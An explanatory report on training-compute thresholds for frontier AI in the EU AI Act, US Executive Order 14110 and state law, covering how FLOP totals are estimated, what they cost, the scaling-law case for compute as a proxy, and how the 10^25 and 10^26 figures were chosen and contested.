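# Training-compute thresholds for frontier AI in law and treaties

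## What is a training-compute threshold, and why do lawmakers use one?

A training-compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on how much arithmetic went into training an AI model. Developers of models above the cutoff have extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California and New York set theirs ten times as high, at 10^26, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). The higher figure entered US policy in October 2023 with President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked.

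Lawmakers who write these rules worry about what a model can do, such as help a novice develop a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They use the number of operations in training as a proxy for these abilities. How well a threshold works depends largely on how closely that number tracks ability and on how the law treats a model that exceeds it.

### What the number counts

The chips that train AI models mostly add and multiply numbers stored in a format called floating point. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A threshold refers to the total number of operations in a whole training run, which is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, given in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training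 Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at full speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25, which is why developers run thousands of chips at once.

All this arithmetic goes into adjusting a model. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them. The developer feeds it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model predicts the next token, and the training software then shifts the parameters slightly to improve that prediction. Repeating this over trillions of tokens gives the model grammar, knowledge of many facts and some ability to reason.

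Developers call this first, largest stage pre-training. A second stage, post-training, shapes the resulting model for use. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) describes tuning the pre-trained model to follow instructions and suit human preferences, and improving particular skills such as coding. Running the model after training is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can, over time, use far more compute for answers than for training. The legal thresholds count only training compute.

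There is less agreement on how much of the training they should count. Heim and Koessler recommend counting pre-training alone. When they wrote, fine-tuning, the common form of post-training, usually added about 1 percent to the total, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Many firms may also fine-tune the same model, and each would have to measure again. A recital to the AI Act instead counts everything, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. When post-training's share is as small as it was in 2024, the two methods seldom place a model on different sides of a threshold. They would do so more often if developers moved a large part of their compute into post-training.

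### Estimating the total

Nobody needs to count operations one by one. A short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The formula comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two come from the forward pass, in which the model processes the token by multiplying each parameter by an incoming value and adding the product to a running sum. About four more come from the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations because it computes two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters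 and one for the intermediate values, and each set takes about as many operations as the forward pass.

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's 2024 family, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is also the figure that Meta reports. The model stands at nearly four times the European line and a little over a third of the American one.

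The estimate also closely matches published figures for other models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists it at 3.14 × 10^23. One worked example in the guidelines on the Act from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports the Commission's figure as 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which the formula also gives.

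The formula leaves out attention, the operation in which a language model compares each token with the others in view. The compute this takes grows with the length of text the model handles at once, but for models of GPT-3's generation it was typically under 10 percent of the total. A more important complication is the "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model works on any given token. N should then be the number of active parameters, which is how *UberWeb* (2026) applies the formula. For example, a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them per token, trained on as much text as Llama 3.1 405B, would take about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than half the European threshold, even though the model has more than twice as many parameters as Llama.

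A second method multiplies the number of chips by the running time and the useful speed of each chip. The Commission's guidelines accept either method, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. The two methods are consistent for Llama. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing roughly 400 trillion useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the chip's rated maximum. At that rate, all the chips together would take about 67 days of continuous running to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

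### What the figures cost

The same speed can be used to estimate the cost of reaching a threshold. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, an H100 performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour. Reaching 10^25 operations therefore takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, which cost about $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Reaching 10^26 costs about $140 million. On these assumptions, training Llama 3.1 405B would have cost around $53 million.

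Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated half that cost at the same hourly price in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). Clark assumed that developers would train with a shorter, 8-bit number format, which the H100 handles twice as fast. This gave $6.9 million for 10^25 operations and $69 million for 10^26. Clark then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which raised the estimates to about $10 million and $104 million. Heim and Koessler estimate $7 million and $70 million at $1.80 an hour, a price they call rather optimistic.

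The estimates differ by a factor of two, which is small compared with the factor of ten between the two legal figures. They cover only chip time for one large run, so the full cost of a new model, including salaries and the many smaller experiments beforehand, is a good deal higher. Clark judged in 2024 that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run, while many companies had spent more than $10 million. The cost of reaching a fixed threshold falls as hardware improves. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years.

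### Why more compute has tended to mean more capability

The evidence that compute tracks ability begins with scaling laws, which describe changes in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, following a power law. In their fit, with model size and data well matched to the compute budget, loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), so each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by about 11 percent. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also finds an approximate power law for standard language models in new experiments. This relationship is an observed regularity that nobody has derived as a law of nature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between experimental settings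 and which levels off toward a floor.

Even an 11 percent fall in prediction error from a tenfold increase in compute matters, because lower error has generally come with better performance on tasks people care about. Meta relied on this link when it planned Llama 3. Its team trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, then fitted one curve from compute to the likelihood that a model assigns to correct answers, and a second from that likelihood to test scores. The team used these curves to forecast the performance of the 405-billion-parameter model, which was trained with thousands of times more compute than the largest of the small models. On the science test that the team shows, the forecast was only slightly too low.

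Particular skills can improve less smoothly as training compute grows. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. This explanation offers regulators limited reassurance, because they often care about all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether an attack works.

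Scaling laws also describe little beyond pre-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The best-supported link between compute and ability therefore covers only part of what makes a finished model capable.

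### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, have made the fullest argument for using compute in law. They want to use it as a low-cost initial filter that picks out the few models that deserve a closer look and leaves the rest alone. Their first reason is that compute correlates with capability, which they call the most important feature of compute and perhaps the most controversial. Their other reasons are practical, and much of their argument depends on them.

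One reason lawmakers use compute thresholds is that developers know roughly how much compute a large training run will use before it starts, because they have to reserve thousands of chips and a large budget. A regulator can therefore require measures such as protection against theft while the model is still in training. Because there is not yet a model to test, a test of its abilities could not trigger that duty in time.

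Compute is also a single number that a developer can work out from a model's specifications or from chip records. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* reports that, when defining which models count as general-purpose, the Commission preferred one compute figure that developers can estimate to a list of tasks or capabilities. A compute threshold is hard to evade because, with a given training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under it gets a weaker model. If the threshold were a test score, a developer might train the model to score low on that test and lose little else.

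Outsiders can also partly verify the compute figure. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. This helps less with the largest developers. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 on its own clusters, so a regulator would need another way to verify the figure.

A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations also keeps the regulatory burden off university laboratories and young companies that cannot spend millions of dollars on one training run. The developers it covers can presumably afford a team of testers. This advantage shrinks as chips get cheaper, unless the threshold is raised.

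Instead of using a compute threshold, lawmakers could test what models can do and regulate the dangerous ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists several difficulties with this approach. There are no standard tests, and results can change with small changes in the wording of a question. Thorough testing is slow and expensive, and it requires access that companies have been reluctant to give. Even when a test doesn't find an ability, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it. These difficulties are good reasons not to test every developer's models, and they support using a cheap filter first to decide which ones to test.

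### What a filter should not decide

Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds but call compute only a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. The last depends heavily on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared. They conclude that the cruder the measure, the lighter and more reversible the duties it triggers should be. In their view, crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification, testing and a few precautions that the developer may drop if the tests turn out well. The test results should then determine which lasting safeguards the model needs.

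Other fields of law use thresholds in the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they pose to society. Regulators use this number to decide which platforms to examine, although a platform does not become harmful at exactly 45 million users.

The argument deals much better with harmless models above the threshold than with dangerous models below it. A harmless model above the threshold has to go through some testing and paperwork, and the second stage can then exempt it from further requirements. A dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second stage. Heim and Koessler suggest adding a safety margin, by setting the threshold lower than present knowledge strictly requires, and writing separate rules for specialised models. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below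 the threshold as carrying systemic risk, but the Commission must first notice the model by some other means, which is what the filter was supposed to do. The more serious question for a law of this kind is therefore how often a compute threshold misses dangerous models.

### Triggers and ceilings

The thresholds discussed so far are triggers, which developers may cross freely but which impose duties once crossed. The AI Act and the state laws in California and New York use triggers. A ceiling is a threshold that developers may not cross. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes proposals that add a ceiling above the trigger, beyond which nobody may develop or deploy a model. These proposals allow narrow exceptions, such as for an international consortium working on safety or for training runs with strong evidence that they are safe. A permit requirement falls between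 a trigger and a ceiling. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a US proposal, would have required developers of high-compute models to submit a safety plan and obtain permission before training.

A number that is accurate enough for a trigger may be far too rough for a ceiling. If a trigger catches the wrong model, the developer loses time and money. A misplaced ceiling bans a harmless and perhaps valuable model, or permits a dangerous one with the law's apparent approval, and no later test corrects either mistake unless the rule provides for one. Heim and Koessler's argument supports triggers but doesn't directly support ceilings. Anyone who proposes a ceiling needs further reasons, such as a belief that the dangers above it are so grave or so hard to test for that a rough limit is better than none.

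A ceiling can also be based on something other than training compute. Kaplan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recently proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. These limits would be tied more directly to capability than compute limits are.

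### Compute, capability and risk

Lawmakers and companies can also set thresholds based on quantities other than compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the computing resources used to train a model. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do in tests, for example whether it can give workable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A risk threshold states how likely a harm of a given severity may be before it becomes unacceptable.

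Older industries have numerical risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable, and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider such thresholds ideal for AI too, because they address what society cares about. But nobody can yet reliably estimate these probabilities for AI. Unlike an airliner, which has a known set of parts and a long record of failures, a general-purpose model has an open-ended list of uses and a short history.

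They therefore recommend that companies state how much risk would be too much and use that to help decide which capabilities call for extra safeguards. Companies should then rely mainly on capability tests when deciding whether to train or release a model. Companies and regulators should use compute only as a first step, to identify which models to examine. The AI Act combines capability and compute thresholds. Its legal test for systemic risk is chiefly whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet that test, though its developer may contest the presumption.

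## Why did the European Union choose 10^25?

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The figure of 10^25 became public only in the last days of bargaining, in December 2023, and there is little public record of how negotiators chose it.

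### The bargain of December 2023

By autumn 2023, Parliament, Council and Commission were negotiating the final text in closed meetings known as trilogues. Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, wanted two tiers of rules, with the stricter tier for "high-impact" foundation models (the usual name at the time for large general models). The talks stalled on 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for such models, preferring to let companies regulate themselves through a code of conduct (Bareis, 2023). Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributed the three governments' change of course to pressure from domestic AI companies and warned that the change could endanger the whole Act.

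The Commission then drafted a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. As ambassadors prepared to discuss foundation models on 1 December, France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Spanish approach, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

The number became public about a week later. On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report by the news outlet Euractiv, which had seen a compromise document. Under that text, any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would automatically count as "systemic". A new annex would list criteria by which the AI Office, a new body within the Commission, could add other models. Open-source models would be exempt from most of the rules. The institutions reached political agreement on 8 December.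 *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the substance of the deal partly to Parliament's position and its structure to the Council's, with elements taken from the Digital Services Act.

### Reasons on the record, and guesses

The only reason the European Commission has given for the figure is that it would capture the frontier models of the day. Officials said this at a press briefing after the deal, and called the figure an initial threshold that they could update. They added that lawmakers had not discussed whether it would apply to OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, according to *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. Techzine complained in its account of the briefing, *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, that nobody could tell whom the stricter rules were for. A year later, in *General Purpose AI Models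 in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission repeated the aim of capturing the most advanced models, which it attributed to "a handful of companies".

The two statements from the briefing are hard to reconcile. Choosing a compute figure to target current frontier models requires some idea of how much compute those models used. The politicians may have left that question to technical staff, but the officials did not give that explanation.

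Outside researchers have estimated GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold, though OpenAI has never published a figure. On 9 December 2023, the day after the agreement, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker wrote that, to his knowledge, GPT-4, potentially Gemini, and perhaps one or two more models exceeded the threshold. Hacker (2023) thought this was too few and the threshold too high. The US threshold of 10^26, published six weeks earlier, was about five times GPT-4's estimated compute. 10^25 was therefore the highest power of ten that would still cover GPT-4, the best-known model at the time.

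That fits the Commission's stated aim, but it is a reconstruction. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, also reconstructs the reasoning, saying that the figure was "likely" meant to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. The choice may also have been political. Only a few models crossed the threshold in 2023, the best known of them American, so it put little burden on French and German developers, which may have helped their governments accept a second tier. The timing is consistent with this theory, but the Commission does not mention it in its own explanation.

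The Act itself does not explain how legislators arrived at 10^25. In recital 111, part of the preamble that explains the articles, they treat training compute as a relevant approximation of a model's capabilities, but they give no calculation linking 10^25 operations to any particular danger. The exponent is instead based on the state of the market in late 2023.

### From the number to legal duties

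Under the Act, whose current wording appears on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk category in two ways. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to that. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

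The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, issued on 18 July 2025, set out how the Commission interprets these provisions. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Commission treats high-impact capabilities as a standard that rises as the best models improve. The Act's compute threshold is a fixed number, so it will stop matching that standard unless someone adjusts it. Article 51(3) provides for this through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the Commission adopts by itself and that Parliament or the Council may block. Under the article, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art, which the law firm Pinsent Masons calls a statutory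 duty. But the Commission also judges when a change is necessary, so it has plenty of room to wait.

#### Notification

The Act uses "provider" for the company or body that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. This duty, set out in Article 52, applies wherever the provider is based. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the two weeks start then. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it was calculated.

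A provider whose estimate falls below 10^25 FLOP must keep counting for as long as it develops the model. The Commission treats everything the provider does to the model after pre-training starts, including work after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is then 1.1 × 10^25, so the company has to notify the Commission.

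#### Rebuttal

Along with the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. In practice, it must show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, using benchmark results or, if training has not finished, forecasts of those results. The provider has the burden of proof. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the argument is easier to make for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 than for one at 9 × 10^25.

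A company cannot escape the category by showing that it has made a very capable model safe, because in the Commission's view safeguards manage the risk without removing it. If a company argues that its model should be outside the category, the duties still apply until the Commission accepts the argument. If the relevant facts later change substantially, the company must notify the Commission again.

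This is stricter than the scheme Heim and Koessler had in mind, in which good test results let a developer drop its precautions. In the EU, a frontier model stays subject to the extra obligations even if it does well on safety tests, and only models behind the frontier can be exempted.

#### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute, performance on benchmarks and the model's reach. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in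 the Union have access. Once six months have passed since the decision, a provider may ask the Commission to reconsider, but only for reasons that have arisen in the meantime.

#### The duties and their enforcement

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers may skip the documentation, unless their model carries systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

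These obligations began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market were given two more years to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, order independent evaluations and, in extreme cases, have a model withdrawn from the market (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, 2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A provider whose model crosses the threshold risks a fine if it does not report it, and its duties apply from the moment the model crossed.

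### What goes into the total

Under recital 111, the training-compute total includes compute used in all methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The Commission's general rule is to count any compute that contributed to those capabilities, and its guidelines include specific cases.

| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
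| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Experiments whose only result is what the staff learned | No |
| Training the "parent" model used in distillation | No |
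| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |

Synthetic data, meaning training material written by another model, can push a new model's total compute over the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If a developer uses a model with 200 billion active parameters to write practice problems with worked solutions, and keeps only the best tenth, it has to generate ten trillion tokens to end up with one trillion. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If training the new model itself takes 7 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold. Counting only the samples the developer kept would give 7.4 × 10^24.

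The rules are more lenient on distillation. The developer counts the operations the parent model uses to generate private training data, but not the far larger number used to train the parent. A small model can therefore gain much of a frontier model's ability while its official total stays low. The Commission would have to use its designation power to cover such a model.

Providers may use any method of estimation, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. A company that trains with 8-bit numbers to halve its chip bill, as Clark assumed in his cost estimates, does not lower its compute total.

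### A second figure, with its working shown

The Act sets no compute threshold for its lower tier, general-purpose models. It defines them as models that show "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. That is hard for a small company to check, so the Commission added an indicative test, which a model meets if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can produce text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt.

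The reasoning here is public. Recital 98 mentions models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size at between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23. It had suggested 10^22 in its consultation paper, according to the comparison of the two versions in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure after deciding that several of its original examples, which academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover.

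Even so, 10^23 is a lot of compute for a model with exactly a billion parameters. By the 6 × N × D formula, such a model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach it, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Developers do now train small models this heavily. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

A model's actual abilities can override the indicator. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech meets the indicator, since it produces text, but it falls outside the definition because it does only one thing. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still falls within the definition if it turns out to be exceptionally versatile.

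The Commission took a class of models that lawmakers had described, estimated their training compute and set a threshold near those estimates. The negotiators of 2023 may have arrived at 10^25 in a similar way, using GPT-4, but they published no table of estimates.

### When another company modifies the model

Many firms take an existing model and train it further. The Commission considers such a firm the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, that happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

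Consider a bank that downloads Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A third of that is about 1.27 × 10^25. The bank trains the model further on 100 billion tokens of financial text:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^11 ≈ 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

This is 0.6 percent of the original compute, so the bank does not become a provider. To reach a third of the original compute, it would need to train on about 5.2 trillion tokens, which would cost nearly $18 million at the speed and price used earlier for Nvidia's H100 chips. Beyond that point, the Commission would presume that the bank's version has high-impact capabilities, as the original does, and the bank would have to notify it and take on the higher tier's duties.

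If a firm does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If Meta had kept its figures secret and given the bank no way to estimate them, the bank would have reached this lower limit after about 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter as many.

The Commission admits that few modifications meet the one-third test today and describes the test as forward-looking. It reasons that so much extra training will probably change the model in ways its first developer could not foresee. That seems right, but fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests may also change its risk considerably, and it takes so little compute that it would not meet the test.

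### The campaign to change the figure

Hacker wanted a lower threshold in 2023, but most of the pressure since then has been to raise it. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that France asked the Commission in a paper dated 20 January 2025 to review the figure urgently, before the duties began that August. By July, France and Germany were both pushing for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reports that the German government has proposed going further and rethinking the criteria for high-impact capabilities, which now rest mainly on compute.

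The Joint Research Centre study makes the most detailed case for a higher threshold, though it does not represent the Commission's position. Erben and colleagues, including Lennart Heim, who also co-wrote Heim and Koessler, recommend 10^26. They argue that 10^25 captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator can properly examine only a limited number. They would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and would review it twice a year. They also suggest a threshold that could adjust automatically, such as one set an order of magnitude below the largest known training run.

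They acknowledge that there are reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. It may need to be lowered as algorithms improve, because developers can then reach a given level of capability with less compute. It may need to be raised as society learns to cope with that level of capability, or if the regulator runs short of staff. The right choice depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to identify the models at the frontier, it has to rise as training runs grow. But raising it is a mistake if the aim is to cover every model able to do a certain kind of damage, since a model that could help with a cyberattack last year can still do so after better models appear.

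The study lists this as an open question but still recommends 10^26. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours the frontier reading, because it refers to the capabilities of "the most advanced models". Its definition of systemic risk supports that reading less, because it is also based on harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights, which does not depend on a model's rank.

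Other proposals would keep the 10^25 threshold and supplement it. The think tank ICFG wants a third tier for "severe systemic risk", with a higher compute threshold and tougher requirements. A separate Joint Research Centre study proposes counting a model's users, as CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* explains. Counting users would bring the AI Act closer to the Digital Services Act.

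The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. It planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the broader systemic-risk criteria. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months.

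The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the AI Act in 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the compute threshold. In late November 2026 the European Commission still gave the figure in Article 51 as 10^25. Until that changes, a company whose new model exceeds the threshold but is well behind the frontier has to notify the Commission, take on the full set of duties and argue to have them lifted, separately for each model.

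## Why did the United States choose 10^26, and how did the figure reach state law?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, almost six weeks before the EU's negotiators agreed on 10^25. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the order the first living example of a compute threshold. The administration chose 10^26, which no known model had reached, and treated it as provisional. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California legislators had already taken up the number, and it is now in state law.

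### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general models that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report any training they were doing or planning, how they protected it and the finished model's parameters from theft, and the results of red-team tests. Until the government issued guidance on testing, those results had to include any tests of whether the model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find flaws in software or copy itself.

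A company cannot know before training whether its model will be dangerous in this sense. The order therefore told the Secretary to define technical conditions that a company could check, and set interim ones. Companies had to report a model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre that had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

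The order doesn't explain why the figure for biological models is lower. Its drafters presumably expected these models to be much smaller than language models but more directly useful to someone designing a pathogen. At the $2 an hour used earlier for Nvidia's H100 chips, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, so a well-funded university laboratory could exceed the figure.

The cluster threshold is a speed of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. At the 40 percent efficiency that Meta achieved with Llama 3, it would take about a month. Such a cluster needs roughly 100,000 H100s. A company could still train a reportable model on a cluster below the reporting threshold by running it for longer. Meta's 16,384 chips had only about a sixth of the threshold capacity, but they could have performed 10^26 operations in six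 months.

That made little difference to American developers, since they had to report if they exceeded either figure. It mattered more in another part of the section, which directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models that could be used in cyberattacks. The interim test there required both 10^26 operations and a cluster capable of 10^20 per second, so a foreign customer training slowly on fewer chips would not have met it.

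### Above every known model

Officials said very little about why they chose 10^26. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, one senior official told reporters that, to their understanding, the threshold would "not catch any system currently on the market" and was aimed at the next generation. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, attended a White House briefing and left with the same understanding. *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) reports Scharre's account and an estimate from the research organisation Epoch that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of the threshold amount of compute.

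Epoch also found that the compute used to train AI models had been doubling every six months. At that pace, a fivefold increase takes about 14 months, so the officials' expectation about the next generation was reasonable. But it would have been equally reasonable with a threshold of 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26. Neither account includes a calculation of what a model trained with 10^26 operations could do. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the threshold arbitrary. That seems fair for the exact number, but less so for the decision to set it above GPT-4's training compute.

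That decision is the main reason the American and European figures differ. The EU set its figure below GPT-4's estimated compute because it was writing duties for products already on sale. The White House wanted advance notice of products that did not exist yet, and according to CIO Dive, it had not considered restricting systems that were already public.

The higher figure also suited a government whose legal authority was uncertain. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president gather information from industry and influence production for national defence. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, told Henshall that using it to force disclosure was "very aggressive" and open to challenge. But he doubted that anyone would sue, because nearly all the companies concerned were already cooperating voluntarily. A lower threshold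 would have covered more companies, including some that were not already cooperating. Clark predicted in March 2024 that the EU's 10^25 threshold would cover far more companies than its drafters expected.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists objected early on that if reporting put trade secrets at risk, companies would have a reason to build equally good models with less compute. This was a modest worry in 2023, because the order did not penalise a bad test result. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology said it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed.

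### The federal rules that followed

The Commerce Department had the authority to replace 10^26 with its own figure, and most of a year to do so. In January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing such models. On 11 September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required companies to report every quarter on their recent work and their plans for the next six months. A company that no longer met the conditions would have had to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

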